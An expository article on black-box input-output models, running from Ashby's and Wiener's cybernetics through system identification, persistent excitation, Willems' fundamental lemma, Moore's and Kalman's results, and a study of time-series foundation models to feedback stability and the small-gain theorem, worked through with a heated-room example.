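# Black-box models of complex systems and why they fail when mechanisms change

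## What a black-box model is and what it assumes

A black-box model describes a system only by its inputs and outputs, without saying what happens inside. An input is anything outside the system that acts on it, and an output is anything about the system that someone observes. A doctor who knows how far a given dose of a drug will lower blood pressure, but not which receptor the drug binds to, is using a black-box model of the patient. Ashby (1956), in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, a textbook on control in machines and animals, gives the simpler example of a child who learns to move a door's latch by turning the handle, without seeing the mechanism that connects them.

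A system's mechanism is the set of parts and interactions inside it that produce its behaviour. A black-box model leaves the mechanism out, sometimes because it is inaccessible and sometimes because it isn't needed. This does no harm as long as the mechanism keeps working as it did when the observations were made. If the mechanism changes, nothing in the model reflects the change, and its predictions show no added uncertainty.

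### Origins

The idea comes from circuit theory. In 1921 Franz Breisig described a circuit with two pairs of terminals using only the equations that govern the voltages at those terminals. From 1926 Wilhelm Cauer developed circuit synthesis, in which a designer chooses a relation between input and output and then looks for a circuit that produces it.

During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener worked on a machine to forecast the movements of enemy pilots for anti-aircraft gunners. He could examine only the aircraft's track, not the pilot. *The Ontology of the Enemy* (Galison, 1994) traces how Wiener came to see this predictor as a prototype of the pilot's mind, then of the gunner's, and finally as a model for understanding the universe. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) sets out to define a "behavioristic" study of natural events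 and to classify behaviour.

Two years later, Wiener and the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth published *The Role of Models in Science*, which Shalizi, in *Opening a Closed Box*, ranks among the first self-conscious accounts of how and why scientists use models. They called a system a closed box if an investigator knows it only from its inputs and outputs. Opening the box means including its inner parts in the description. They argued, in a passage quoted in *Philosophy of Modeling* (Podnieks, 2018), that no substantial part of the universe is simple enough to grasp and control without abstraction, which means replacing it with a simpler model of similar structure. They thought science can work only with partial models because the human mind is finite.

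*Building the Black Box* (2020), a history of how cyberneticians used the idea, traces it from an unnamed notion of inputs and outputs to digital representations of the brain, and then to "white boxes" that might replicate black ones. In *A General Black Box Theory*, Bunge (1963) gave the approach a general mathematical form, in which the response depends on the input by a rule that need not be linear (doubling the input need not double the response). He worked out boxes that transmit a signal perfectly, damp it or amplify it. He called his theory superficial because it ignores the structure of the box, and said he built it to show both the capabilities and the limitations of working from the outside.

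### A heated room

Take a room with an electric heater. Let x be the room's temperature in degrees above outdoors, let u be the heater's power in kilowatts, and read both at equal intervals, numbered k. Suppose the readings obey

x[k+1] = 0.9x[k] + 0.5u[k].

Between one reading and the next, the room keeps nine tenths of its temperature difference from outdoors, and each kilowatt of heating adds half a degree. If the room starts at the outdoor temperature and the heater runs at a constant 2 kilowatts, the readings in degrees above the outdoor temperature are 0, 1, 1.9, 2.71 and 3.44, and they approach 10. At 10 degrees above, the room loses one degree per step and the heater adds one, so the temperature stops rising.

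The state of a system is what an observer must know about it now, besides its future inputs, to predict its future outputs. Here the state is the single number x. Someone who knows that the room stands at 6 degrees has no use for the history of how it got there. The mapping is the rule that gives the output for a whole history of inputs, and repeated substitution in the equation produces it. For a room that starts at the outdoor temperature,

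x[k] = 0.5(u[k−1] + 0.9u[k−2] + 0.81u[k−3] + …),

with the sum running back to the first input. Recent heating counts most, and the effect of older heating fades by a tenth per step. The mapping is time-invariant, meaning that it is the same whenever the input arrives: a kilowatt at midnight does what a kilowatt does at noon.

Gain is the factor by which a system enlarges or shrinks a signal. Bunge's amplifying box has a gain above one and his damping box a gain below one, at least where input and output share a unit. In the room they do not, so the gain comes in degrees per kilowatt. The steady gain is the factor after the system has settled under a constant input. To find it, let the temperature stop changing, so that x[k+1] and x[k] are the same number x:

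x = 0.9x + 0.5u, so 0.1x = 0.5u, and x = 0.5u/(1 − 0.9) = 5u.

The steady gain is 5 degrees per kilowatt. The mapping gives the same figure, since 0.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 5. Over a single step, a kilowatt raises the temperature by only half a degree, so a tester who switched the heater on and read the thermometer one step later would see a tenth of the eventual effect.

So far, the person at the heater has set the input u without looking at the thermometer. A thermostat turns the heater up when the room is cold, which creates a feedback loop, an arrangement in which a system's output influences its later input.

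We can't infer from this model what the room is made of. A steady gain of 5 degrees per kilowatt means that the room leaks 0.2 kilowatts for every degree of warmth. Perhaps 0.15 of that goes through the walls and 0.05 through draughts, or the other way round. The equation is the same either way. *The language of control theory*, a short introduction to engineers' block diagrams, explains that infinitely many internal sets of equations ("realizations") can have the same input-output behaviour, though each realization has only one. It treats the physical object that carries out the equations as a separate question.

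### Ashby's procedure

Ashby shows how an observer could describe a system without opening the box by imagining an experimenter with a device that has fallen from a flying saucer. The experimenter must first decide which levers to work and which dials to read. This choice is provisional, because every real system has an indefinitely large number of possible inputs and outputs. He then works the levers and records the input and output at each moment. For example, at 11.18 he does nothing and the box hums steadily; at 11.19 he pushes a switch and the note goes up an octave. Ashby calls this record a protocol. Ashby requires no skill in choosing the inputs, because when the experimenter knows nothing about the box, throwing a die is as defensible as any other method.

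Next comes the search for regularity. In Ashby's worked example the input has two settings, α and β, and the output takes four values, f, g, h and j. Seventeen readings give sixteen transitions from one moment to the next. The experimenter sorts them by the input and output at the time and notes which output followed:

| Input | after f | after g | after h | after j |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α | f | j | j | f |
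| β | h | never observed | h | f |

The pair β and f occurred three times, and h followed each time. No pair in the record led to two different results. The experimenter can therefore treat the box as a determinate machine and use the table to predict its behavior.

One cell in the table is empty because the output g appeared only once, at the start, and nothing in the table leads back to it, so the experimenter cannot return to try β there. Ashby calls such states inaccessible and gives the drastic example of a new type of enemy mine that explodes under investigation. An animal that learns is a milder case, since after the first trials it is no longer untrained. A psychologist interested in the species can use a fresh animal, but someone who studies a single economy or a single patient cannot replace it with a fresh one.

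If the same pair leads to different results, Ashby says the experimenter can add variables, as a chemist does when he finds that a reaction behaves erratically unless he accounts for traces of chloride. Or he can give up step-by-step prediction and look for regular averages. Modern identification methods, which estimate a mapping from noisy records, are far more elaborate but still work from a protocol.

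Ashby argues that everything an experimenter can learn from the box, for given inputs and outputs, comes from re-coding the protocol, the record of those inputs and outputs: "all that, and nothing more". He cites Claude Shannon's proof that indefinitely many networks of relays and switches can produce any given behaviour. For example, the protocol may show that current flows only when two relays are both energised, without showing how the relays are wired.

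### Memory and the parts out of sight

In the worked example, the present output and input were enough to determine the next output. Often, though, the observer cannot see all the relevant variables. Ashby considers a box with two parts, A and Z, which both respond to the same input. Part A shows behaviour B only when the input is at α and Z is in condition y, and Z is in condition y only if the input was at µ one step earlier. An observer who can see Z reports that B appears whenever the input is at α and Z is in condition y. An observer who cannot see Z finds that B appears only some of the times the input is at α. He can still predict B reliably if he looks further back in his record, because B appears whenever µ came just before α.

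The colleague, who cannot see Z, will say that the box has memory, and the observer who sees Z will deny it. Ashby does not take sides, because they are talking about different systems, only one of which includes Z. He treats memory as a concept that observers use to fill the gap when they cannot see part of a system. His example is a friend's dog that runs to a corner and cringes when a car goes past. The friend explains that a car ran over the dog six months ago. The accident explains the cringing only because it left a trace that is still in the dog, and anyone who could observe that trace could explain the cringing without referring to the accident.

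A long enough record can therefore stand in for a hidden part, provided the record reveals that part's condition. In Ashby's example it does, because each condition of Z corresponds to exactly one recognisable event in the input record. If Z could also reach y for reasons that left no trace in the record, or if the decisive event came before the record began, the colleague's predictions could still fail however long he studied his protocol.

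The heated room has the same problem if its walls are thick. Suppose two identical rooms are both at 10 degrees with the heater at 2 kilowatts. One has been heated all day and has warm walls, while the other has just had a burst of heat that warmed the air but left the walls cold. Their next temperature readings will differ, so air temperature alone does not specify the state. The observer also needs either a thermometer in the wall or a record of the heater's output over the past several hours.

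### Four assumptions

Anyone who relies on yesterday's readings to use the room equation tomorrow assumes, first, that the listed inputs are the ones that matter. The equation includes the heater and the outdoor temperature, relative to which x is measured, but leaves out sunshine, an open window or twenty guests. If none of these varied during the readings, the data contain no evidence that they matter.

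The user also assumes that the mapping stays the same. Ashby remarks that nobody can conduct the same experiment twice, and that an experimenter can only run another that differs in ways everyone agrees to neglect. Damp insulation and a worn door seal can be neglected while their effects are small, but 0.9 becomes incorrect once those effects grow.

A black-box model also assumes that the system's state can be observed or reconstructed from the recorded data. In the room with thick walls, this assumption can fail even though the model includes every input and the building has not changed.

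Finally, the user assumes that the part does not change when it is connected to something else or controlled. Ashby warns against expecting a whole to reproduce the properties of its parts, using rubber as an example. Chemists spent years looking for what made the rubber molecule contract, then found that a single molecule does not contract when stretched and released. Rubber contracts because many molecules jostle one another. Similarly, readings from a room with its doors shut may predict poorly how that room behaves once it is part of a heated building, or once its occupants learn that a thermostat will make up for any window they open.

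A failed prediction alone is not enough to identify which assumption failed. Suppose the room is at 10 degrees with the heater at 2 kilowatts. The equation predicts 10 for the next reading, but the thermometer shows 9.5. Someone may have opened a window, the insulation may have deteriorated, the walls may still be cold, or a new duct may be drawing air into the room next door. The protocol has the same entry in all four cases, but each requires a different remedy.

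### Why people accept them

The simplest reason to use a black-box model is that it needs fewer measurements. An investigator could estimate both numbers in the room equation in an afternoon with a thermometer. A model of the mechanism would need the conductivity of each wall, the leakage around each door and the heat capacity of the furniture. Sometimes the investigator wants to avoid the expense of opening the box. Ashby recalls a secret, sealed bomb-sight that had become defective, and someone had to decide without opening it whether it was worth sending back for repair.

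Black boxes also let people divide the work. An engineer designing a thermostat can take the room's mapping from a colleague without visiting the building. *The language of control theory* recommends describing one part of a large system in physical detail and reducing the others to input-output relations. A result that follows from the mapping alone holds for every mechanism with that mapping, so the designer doesn't need to know whether heat escapes through the walls or through draughts.

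Black-box models often predict very well. Podnieks quotes the psychologist Kenneth Craik on Lord Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of pulleys and levers that looks nothing like the sea. It adds together oscillations, and the sum closely follows the rise and fall of the water at a given port. Astronomy supplies the frequencies of the oscillations, but their sizes come from past tides at that port. Philosophers and scientists still dispute whether a model that predicts this well lacks anything by leaving out the mechanism. A harbour master could ignore the dispute until someone dredged the channel, which can change the tides so that the sizes fitted to past records may no longer hold.

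## Learning a mapping from inputs and outputs, and what the records cannot show

Ashby's experimenter sorted his record of inputs and outputs into a table of what followed what. A table works if inputs and outputs take only a few values that recur exactly. Thermometer readings seldom repeat exactly, and each has a small error, so engineers doing system identification fit an equation to the record instead. They choose the inputs and the form of the model, fit its coefficients to the record, and check the result on fresh data.

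### From a record to a model

For the heated room, a sensible input switches the heater on and off at irregular intervals, sometimes for one step and sometimes for thirty. Short bursts show how quickly the room responds, and long ones show the temperature it settles at.

Model forms differ in how much they assume. An impulse response lists the effects of a one-step pulse of input, with one number for each later step. For the room, the list begins 0.5, 0.45, 0.405, and the effect takes more than forty steps to shrink to a hundredth of its initial size. This form assumes little beyond linearity and time-invariance, but the engineer has to estimate all those numbers from one noisy record.

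An ARX model (autoregressive with exogenous input) is shorter because it predicts the next output from recent outputs as well as recent inputs. The room equation is an ARX model with two coefficients. A room with thick walls needs two past temperatures and two past heater settings, which together reveal how warm the walls are.

A state-space model introduces state variables explicitly:

x[k+1] = Ax[k] + Bu[k], y[k] = Cx[k] + Du[k].

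Here x is a list of numbers, y is the output, and A, B, C and D are tables of coefficients. The number of state variables, n, is the order of the model. The state variables need not match anything physical. For the room with thick walls, a fitting program may return two variables that each mix air temperature with wall temperature, and the predictions will be just as good as if each variable were one of the temperatures.

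To fit the two coefficients of the room equation, call them a and b. Write x for a temperature reading, u for the heater power at that moment and x′ for the next reading. Least squares picks the a and b that make the sum of squared prediction errors, Σ(x′ − ax − bu)², as small as possible. Setting the derivatives with respect to a and b to zero gives two equations:

aΣx² + bΣxu = Σxx′
aΣxu + bΣu² = Σux′

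Suppose the room starts at the outdoor temperature and the heater runs at 2, 0 and 2 kilowatts. The readings are 0, 1, 0.9 and 1.81, and the equations become

1.81a + 1.8b = 2.529
1.8a + 8b = 5.62

with the single solution a = 0.9 and b = 0.5. Three steps are enough here because the readings contain no errors. With a real thermometer the engineer would want hundreds, so that the errors largely cancel.

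The last step is validation on fresh data, because a model with enough coefficients can reproduce the errors in the record it was fitted to. Predicting only the next reading can be too easy a test. If the room is at 8 degrees and the heater at 2 kilowatts, the next reading is 8.2, so the rule "the next reading will equal this one" misses by only 0.2 degrees even though it ignores the heater. A harder test is to give the model the starting temperature and the heater record, then make it run on its own predictions. The rule then stays at 8 degrees, while the real room warms to 10, or cools towards zero if the heater is turned off.

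### Why a constant input is not enough

Now suppose the engineer leaves the heater at 2 kilowatts and starts recording after the room has settled at 10 degrees. Every line of the record gives the same equation:

10 = 10a + 2b, so b = 5 − 5a.

The true pair, 0.9 and 0.5, satisfies it, but so do 0.5 and 2.5, and 0 and 5. All of them fit perfectly, and no number of further readings can distinguish them, because the second least-squares equation has become a multiple of the first.

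The record does determine the steady gain, b/(1 − a), which equals 5 for every pair on the line except the degenerate a = 1, b = 0. The speed of the response remains unknown. All three models would fit new data from the same settled room, but if the engineer switches the heater off, the true model predicts 9 degrees at the next reading, the second predicts 5 and the third predicts 0.

Software may hide the problem, because reading errors make the two equations slightly different and a program will therefore return a definite answer. If the errors are independent of one another and the record is long, its estimates will be close to a = 0 and b = 5. In a model with these values, the room reaches its final temperature in a single step.

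The remedy is excitation, which means varying the input enough to reveal the mapping. In the standard definition, overlapping windows of L consecutive values from the input record form the columns of a table called a Hankel matrix. A single input is persistently exciting of order L if no row of the table is a weighted sum of the others, which means that no fixed linear relation holds among L consecutive inputs throughout the record.

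A constant input reaches only order 1, because each value equals the one before. A sine wave reaches order 2, because any two consecutive values determine the next. An experimenter with one input needs a record of at least 2L − 1 values to reach order L, according to the length condition in *Behavioral Theory for Stochastic Systems* (2022). A record of that length may still fall short, since the constant heater input stays at order 1 however long it is recorded.

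### One record that contains all the others

In 2005 Jan Willems and co-authors proved what control engineers now call the fundamental lemma. It applies to linear time-invariant systems that are controllable, meaning that suitable inputs can bring the state to any value. If the system's order is at most n and the recorded input is persistently exciting of order L + n, that one record is enough to construct every possible L-step trajectory.

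*Willems' Fundamental Lemma for State-space Systems and its Extension to Multiple Datasets* (2020) explains that any weighted sum of recorded windows is also something the system could do, which follows directly from linearity. More surprisingly, if the inputs excite the system enough, everything it could do over a window of that length is a weighted sum of the recorded ones.

The room has order 1, so predicting two-step episodes takes excitation of order 3 and at least five readings. A single pulse will do. Let the heater run at 0, 0, 1, 0 and 0 kilowatts, so that the temperatures are 0, 0, 0, 0.5 and 0.45. Apart from a first window of zeros, the record contains three two-step windows:

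| Window | Heater power (kW) | Temperature (degrees above outdoors) |
|---|---|---|
| P | 0, then 1 | 0, then 0 |
| Q | 1, then 0 | 0, then 0.5 |
| R | 0, then 0 | 0.5, then 0.45 |

To predict the next temperature of a room that starts at 6 degrees while the heater runs at 2 and then 3 kilowatts, the engineer looks for weights on P, Q and R that reproduce the two heater settings and the first temperature. Three times P, twice Q and twelve times R does this. The second temperature is then 2 × 0.5 + 12 × 0.45 = 6.4. The room equation gives the same result, but the engineer did not have to estimate its coefficients, 0.9 and 0.5.

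The recorded pulse raised the room's temperature by half a degree, but the prediction is for a room at 6 degrees. This extrapolation relies on linearity. A real heater that cuts out above some temperature would not be linear, and the response to the small pulse would not reveal this.

*Data-driven Nonlinear Predictive Control for Feedback Linearizable Systems* (2022) extends this result to the control of certain nonlinear systems, and *System representations in subspaces of finite-sample signals* (2026) applies it to fault detection. If weighted sums of stretches from a healthy system's record can reproduce everything that system can do, then a new stretch of data that no such sum reproduces is evidence that the system has changed. When readings are noisy, even a healthy system's data can't be expected to match exactly, so the test has to judge how close the match is.

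The requirement on the input is also hard to relax. *A new perspective on Willems' fundamental lemma* (2025) contains a proof of the converse. If the input is not persistently exciting of order n + L, then for some controllable system of order n, the record cannot generate all the trajectories. Such an input may still be good enough for a particular system, but an engineer who knows only the system's order cannot be sure that it is.

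### What finite experiments leave open

The fundamental lemma takes the bound on the order as given, which leaves open how an experimenter would get one. In 1956 Edward Moore studied what experiments can establish about machines that have a finite number of states and respond to each input by emitting an output and moving to a new state. *Bell's Theorem from Moore's Theorem* (Fields, 2012) quotes his theorem that, for any machine and any finite set of experiments on it, there are other machines that would have produced the same results but would behave differently in some further experiment.

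The proof rests on the fact that the transitions an experimenter has seen may be the complete rule of a small machine or part of the rule of a larger one. Suppose no run of the experiment lasted longer than 1,000 inputs. A machine with a built-in counter that behaves exactly like the original for 1,000 inputs and jams on the next would have produced the same record. Extending a run to 2,000 inputs would rule out this machine, but not one that jams on input 2,001.

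Fields concludes that observations can put a lower bound on the number of a system's states but never an upper one. He also points out that we can still build a model on the states seen so far and test it. However, fitting every observation to date does not show that the model is complete.

An experimenter may know, perhaps from the size of the machine's memory, that it has at most n states. If the experimenter can also return the machine to its starting state, trying every input sequence of length 2n − 1 is enough to determine how it will respond to any sequence. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Automata, experiments with*, if a machine has r states that all behave differently, an input sequence of length r − 1 is enough to tell any two of them apart. Two candidate machines with n states each can be treated as one machine with 2n states, so if they differ at all, some sequence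 of 2n − 1 inputs will produce different outputs. Candidates that agree on every sequence of that length therefore also agree on all longer ones.

If the number of states is bounded, the experiment needed to identify a machine is finite, though it can still be impractical. With two possible inputs and at most ten states, there are 2¹⁹ input sequences, or 524,288. Without a bound, no algorithm can identify every machine, although the Encyclopedia of Mathematics adds that a large part of them can be identified.

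Even then, the experimenter learns only the behaviour, which other machines may share. Inputs and outputs can determine at most the smallest machine with that behaviour. Calude, Calude and Khoussainov (1996), in *Deterministic Automata*, prove that merging all states with identical future behaviour gives this machine, and that it is unique except for the names of its states.

Moore's other theorem concerns the state in which a machine started. Here the experimenter has the full table of transitions and lacks only the starting point. Consider a machine with four states:

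| State | Output | Next state after input 0 | Next state after input 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Any two of these states give different outputs under some input. But suppose the experimenter has only one copy of the machine, and it outputs 0. If he begins with input 0, states 1 and 3 both lead to state 4, and no later test can distinguish which one the machine started in. If he begins with input 1, the same happens with states 1 and 2, which both lead to state 3. So if the machine began in state 1, he can't establish that after either first input. With a second copy in the same starting state, he could try both inputs and identify the starting state. Ashby drew this contrast between a psychologist with a supply of fresh animals and a doctor with one patient, and here it holds even for an observer who knows the mechanism completely.

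### Parts that inputs do not reach and outputs do not reveal

In 1963, Rudolf Kalman showed exactly which parts of a linear system an input-output description covers. He divided the system's state into four kinds of part, according to whether inputs can affect a part and whether outputs reveal it. In a house where the heater is the input and the thermometer reading is the output, the heater warms the air around the thermometer, and the reading reveals the change. A cupboard behind the heater may warm up without affecting the thermometer. A dying fire in the grate raises the reading, but the heater has no effect on the fire. A freezer in an outbuilding has no connection with either the heater or the thermometer.

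Kalman showed that a linear system's transfer function, the algebraic formula that maps its inputs to its outputs when it starts at rest, depends only on the part of the system that the inputs can affect and that can affect the outputs. The other parts can behave in any way without changing the transfer function.

The omission can be serious. Suppose the room hides a second state variable, the temperature of something smouldering in a sealed cavity:

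x1[k+1] = 0.9x1[k] + 0.5u[k]
x2[k+1] = 1.2x2[k]
y[k] = x1[k]

The thermometer shows only x1, and the heater has no effect on x2. If x2 starts at 1, it grows by 20% at each step and reaches 95.4 at step 25 and 114.5 at step 26. Now suppose the cavity's lining holds up to 100 degrees and any excess adds directly to the thermometer reading. The room equation fits without error through step 25, but it is wrong by 14.5 degrees at step 26 and by 37.4 at step 27.

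Those 25 steps of perfect fit gave no warning, and a better experiment on the heater would not have helped, because no heater schedule changes x2 and no reading before step 26 depends on it. The fundamental lemma does not apply either, because it assumes a controllable system and the input cannot affect x2. The abrupt threshold kept x2 hidden. If a thousandth of x2 had leaked into the reading from the start, a thermometer accurate to a hundredth of a degree could have detected the discrepancy at step 13. Without such a leak, the observer has to measure the cavity itself or know enough about the building to suspect it.

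### Records made under control

An input can reach the output strongly and still appear to have no effect on it. The economist Milton Friedman used the thermostat to make this point about central banks. Let y be the room's deviation from the desired temperature, u the heater power, g the heater's gain and d the effect of the weather:

y = gu + d.

A perfect thermostat sets the heater's power to u = −d/g, which cancels the weather's effect d and keeps the room's deviation from its target, y, at zero. If g is 5 degrees per kilowatt, the heater runs at 2 kilowatts when the weather would pull the room 10 degrees below the target, and at 1 kilowatt when it would pull the room 5 degrees below. The recorded heater power varies but the temperature doesn't, so a regression of y on u finds a coefficient of zero. An analyst who took that coefficient as the heater's effect would turn off the heater that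 is keeping the room at its target. He might also conclude that cold weather has no effect on the room, since d varies while y stays constant.

The input in this record varies widely, but only in response to the disturbance it cancels. A longer record only repeats the pattern. Recording the weather, d, as well doesn't help, because the input, u, moves in lockstep with it and no regression can separate their effects.

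An experimenter can break the exact link between u and d by adding a small random variation w to the heater input, so that u = −d/g + w. The temperature deviation is then y = gw, and a regression of y on w gives the true gain of 5. A regression of y on the total input u would still give the wrong gain. If the thermostat's own adjustments have a variance of 1 and w has a variance of 0.25, the coefficient is 5 × 0.25/1.25, or 1. The experimenter therefore has to record w separately. The room will also be slightly less comfortable during the test, and people who run hospitals or manage currencies may not accept a comparable disruption.

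### Forecasting well and responding correctly

Forecast accuracy, which people often use to judge a model, does not show whether the model responds correctly to a change of input. Someone could forecast the perfectly controlled room without error by writing down zero every time, with no idea what the heater does. In October 2026, a study tested a new class of models on both forecasting and response to input changes.

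Time-series foundation models are large models trained on many recorded series, so that a user can supply a stretch of data and get a forecast without fitting a model. Some also accept the planned future values of an input. Won (2026), in *Attenuated in-context identification in time-series foundation models*, tested three of them: Chronos-2, TimesFM-2.5 and TabPFN-TS. He simulated six kinds of system, from a simple lag with a delay to oscillators with stiffening springs or dry friction. Because the systems were simulated, he could rerun each one from the same state with a different input and measure the true effect of changing the input.

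Each model received 1,024 samples of input and output and predicted the next 128 outputs, once for the original future input and once for each of six alternatives. For the alternatives, Won halved the input, doubled it, removed it, added a step to it, replaced it with a sine wave at the system's resonance, or drew a new random input. His what-if error is the size of the difference between the predicted and true effects of the change, divided by the size of the true effect. An error of 0 means the prediction is exact, and 1 means it is no better than predicting that the change has no effect. For comparison, he fitted ARX and other conventional models to the same samples and reported whichever did best on the test cases, which favours the conventional models.

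TimesFM-2.5 and TabPFN-TS had errors within 0.02 of 1 on every system. Won traced the failure to how these models take in the input by default. TimesFM-2.5 relates each output only to the input at the same moment, but the simulated systems' outputs depend on past inputs. When he also supplied 32 delayed copies of the input, TimesFM-2.5's responses had roughly the right magnitude, though its errors still ranged from 0.40 to 0.87.

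Chronos-2 does use the history of the input. Its predicted effects went in the right direction but had only 0.33 to 0.80 of the true size. The table gives its median what-if errors, the errors after Won trained it further on simulated systems, and those of the best conventional model:

| Simulated system | Chronos-2 | Chronos-2 after further training | Best conventional model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lag with delay | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
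| Oscillator, one mode | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| Oscillator, two modes | 0.68 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| Stiffening spring (Duffing) | 0.79 | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| Saturation between linear parts (Wiener–Hammerstein) | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Dry friction (Coulomb) | 0.61 | 0.30 | 0.35 |

Chronos-2 remained much less accurate than an ARX model even when given more data. On a separate set of one-mode oscillators, its error fell from 0.94 with 128 samples to 0.57 with 8,192, while an ARX model fitted to 256 samples had an error of 0.02. ARX has an advantage here because its equation is the right form for such an oscillator.

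The accuracy of both Chronos-2 and ARX depended on how well the input excited the system. When the recorded input was a single sine wave, the error on the one-mode oscillator was 0.95 for Chronos-2 and 0.84 for ARX. A large pretrained model can make up for information missing from a record only by using knowledge from other data. The further training provided such knowledge with 3,000 simulated series from similar systems, none of them with a single-sine input, and took 26 minutes. On the lag with delay, the retrained model then achieved an error of 0.23 from a single-sine record, against 0.78 for ARX.

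That works only as far as the new system resembles the old ones. On Silverbox, a measured benchmark with a faster resonance than any system in the further training, forecast error rose from 0.544 to 0.629, while ARX's error was 0.077. When Won slowed the record threefold, bringing the resonance into the range of the training systems, the retrained model's error fell to 0.268. Conventional models also remained more accurate on two of the other three measured systems and tied on the third. These comparisons use forecast error because nobody can rerun a measured system from the same state to find the true effect of a different input. Won left out a fourth public benchmark, a positioning system recorded under control. Its output repeats every 624 samples, so a program that copied the past would forecast it perfectly.

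Further training improved Chronos-2's responses to inputs, but it also made the model worse at forecasting ordinary series. On 200 hourly series with no inputs, its scaled error rose from 0.69 to 0.89.

Still, models that forecast well often answer what-if questions well too. Across Won's models and simulated systems, forecast error and what-if error had a rank correlation of 0.92. He attributes this to the systems he chose, in which an unpredictable input drives the output, so forecasting well requires predicting the response to that input correctly. He contrasts them with buildings, where much of the temperature record follows from conditions other than the heater, so a model can forecast accurately and still be wrong about what the heater does.

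## How fixed mappings support stability proofs and control

An engineer who knows how the heated room responds to its heater can predict whether the temperature will settle once the thermometer controls the heater. The prediction uses only this mapping from heater to temperature, so it stays valid as long as the mapping does.

### Controlling the room

Let r be the target temperature, in degrees above outdoors, and let a thermostat set the heater's power in proportion to the shortfall:

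u[k] = K(r − x[k]).

The number K is the thermostat's gain, in kilowatts per missing degree. Putting this rule into the room equation gives

x[k+1] = (0.9 − 0.5K)x[k] + 0.5Kr.

The factor 0.9 − 0.5K is the loop multiplier. Each step multiplies the room's distance from its resting temperature by this factor, so the room returns to that temperature if the factor is between −1 and 1, which requires K between −0.2 and 3.8. Above 3.8, the thermostat overcorrects so much that each swing past the resting temperature is larger than the one before. Below −0.2, the thermostat adds heat as the room warms, faster than the room can lose it.

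With K = 2 and a target of 10 degrees, the multiplier is −0.1. If the room starts at the outdoor temperature, its temperature goes from 0 to 10, 9, 9.1 and then 9.09 degrees. It settles short of the target because the heater stays on only while there is a shortfall. Setting x[k+1] equal to x[k] gives a resting temperature of 0.5Kr/(0.1 + 0.5K), which is 0.909r when K is 2. At 9.09 degrees the shortfall is 0.91, so the heater runs at 1.82 kilowatts, which at 5 degrees per kilowatt is just enough to hold the room there.

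The governor on James Watt's steam engines, which used spinning weights to throttle the steam, had the same limitation. Weinberger (2025) points out in *Homeostasis and Causal Control* that the engine's speed still depended weakly on the load, although many accounts say the governor held it constant. Raising K shrinks the room's shortfall, but raising it too far makes disturbances fade slowly. At K = 3.6 the room settles at 0.947 of the target, but the multiplier is −0.9, so a disturbance takes 22 steps to fade to a tenth of its size.

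The thermostat can eliminate the shortfall by changing the power by c(r − x[k]) at each step instead of setting it directly. If the room temperature settles, it settles exactly on target, because any remaining error would keep changing the power. However, the loop is stable only for a narrow range of c, between 0 and 0.2.

If someone opens a window and the room keeps only 0.6 of its warmth from one reading to the next, the steady gain falls from 5 degrees per kilowatt to 0.5/(1 − 0.6), or 1.25. With the heater left at a constant 2 kilowatts, the room would fall from 10 degrees to 2.5. With the thermostat at K = 2, the loop multiplier becomes −0.4, which is still between −1 and 1, so the room settles at 1/1.4, or 0.714, of the target. The thermostat raises the heater's output from 1.82 to 5.71 kilowatts without any information about the window.

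So a model whose steady gain was wrong by a factor of four was still good enough to choose K. The thermostat acts on the measured temperature, which includes the effect of the window. In *Fundamental Characteristics of Feedback Mechanisms*, Antsaklis says that engineers use feedback at all because they are uncertain about the system and its surroundings.

The tolerance has limits. With the window open, the system is stable only for K between −0.8 and 3.2. A thermostat with K = 3.5 works with the window shut, where the multiplier is −0.85. When the window opens, the multiplier becomes −1.15 and the swings grow by 15% a step until the heater reaches its limits. This happens because the leakier room retains less of the warmth that was partly cancelling the thermostat's overcorrection, even though such a room might seem easier to keep from overheating.

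### The small-gain theorem

The room has one state variable and a known equation, but a loop of two parts, each with dozens of hidden states, needs a different method. Stability here means that bounded disturbances cause bounded responses. In *On the input-output stability of time-varying nonlinear feedback systems Part one*, Zames (1966) set out to derive the boundedness of a feedback system from properties of the open loop, at first without assuming that any part of the system was linear or time-invariant.

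The simplest such condition is the small-gain theorem. Here, a part's gain is the largest factor by which it can multiply the size of any signal, starting from rest. If the gain is 0.8, an input that never exceeds 1 produces an output that never exceeds 0.8, whatever the input's shape.

Let part A receive a signal e and pass its output to part B. B's output returns to A's input, where a disturbance d joins it:

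e = d + B(A(e)).

Write ‖e‖ for the largest size that e reaches up to some time T. If A has gain α and B has gain β, the signal that comes back around the loop is no larger than αβ‖e‖, and therefore

‖e‖ ≤ ‖d‖ + αβ‖e‖.

If αβ is less than one, moving the last term to the left and dividing gives

‖e‖ ≤ ‖d‖/(1 − αβ).

Up to any finite time T, ‖e‖ is finite, so the subtraction is valid. The bound does not depend on T, so it holds however long the loop runs.

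Suppose part A has a gain of 0.8 and part B has a gain of 1.1. Part B can enlarge signals, but part A shrinks them enough to compensate. The gains multiply to 0.88, so the loop is stable. A disturbance of size 1 comes back as at most 0.88 after one trip around the loop, 0.77 after two and 0.68 after three. The original disturbance and all its returns add up to at most 1/(1 − 0.88), so the loop enlarges a disturbance by at most about 8.3 times.

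With gains of 0.8 and 1.3, the product is 1.04, so the test no longer guarantees stability. The loop may be unstable. If A multiplies by 0.8, and B multiplies by 1.3 and delays the result by one step, a disturbance grows by 4% on each trip around the loop and doubles in 18 trips. But a loop can fail the test by a wide margin and still be stable, as the heated room shows. The room's worst-case gain is 5 degrees per kilowatt, the same as its steady gain. This is because every number in its impulse response is positive, so no input of at most a kilowatt can heat the room more than a constant kilowatt does. With K = 2, the product of the gains is 10, yet the loop multiplier is −0.1 and the room settles almost at once.

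The theorem misses this because it doesn't account for signs, so it treats a signal that returns to oppose the disturbance the same as one that reinforces it. For the room, it guarantees stability only when K is between −0.2 and 0.2. The lower limit is exact, since a thermostat with K below −0.2 makes the room's temperature run away, but the upper limit is far too cautious.

An engineer can recover the lost range by splitting the thermostat's rule into a baseline with K = 1.8 and a remainder that covers whatever else the thermostat does. Under the baseline, the loop multiplier is zero, so an extra kilowatt raises the next reading by half a degree and has no effect after that. The gain of the room with its baseline thermostat is therefore 0.5. The theorem now allows any remainder with a gain below 2, which covers every K between −0.2 and 3.8, the full range.

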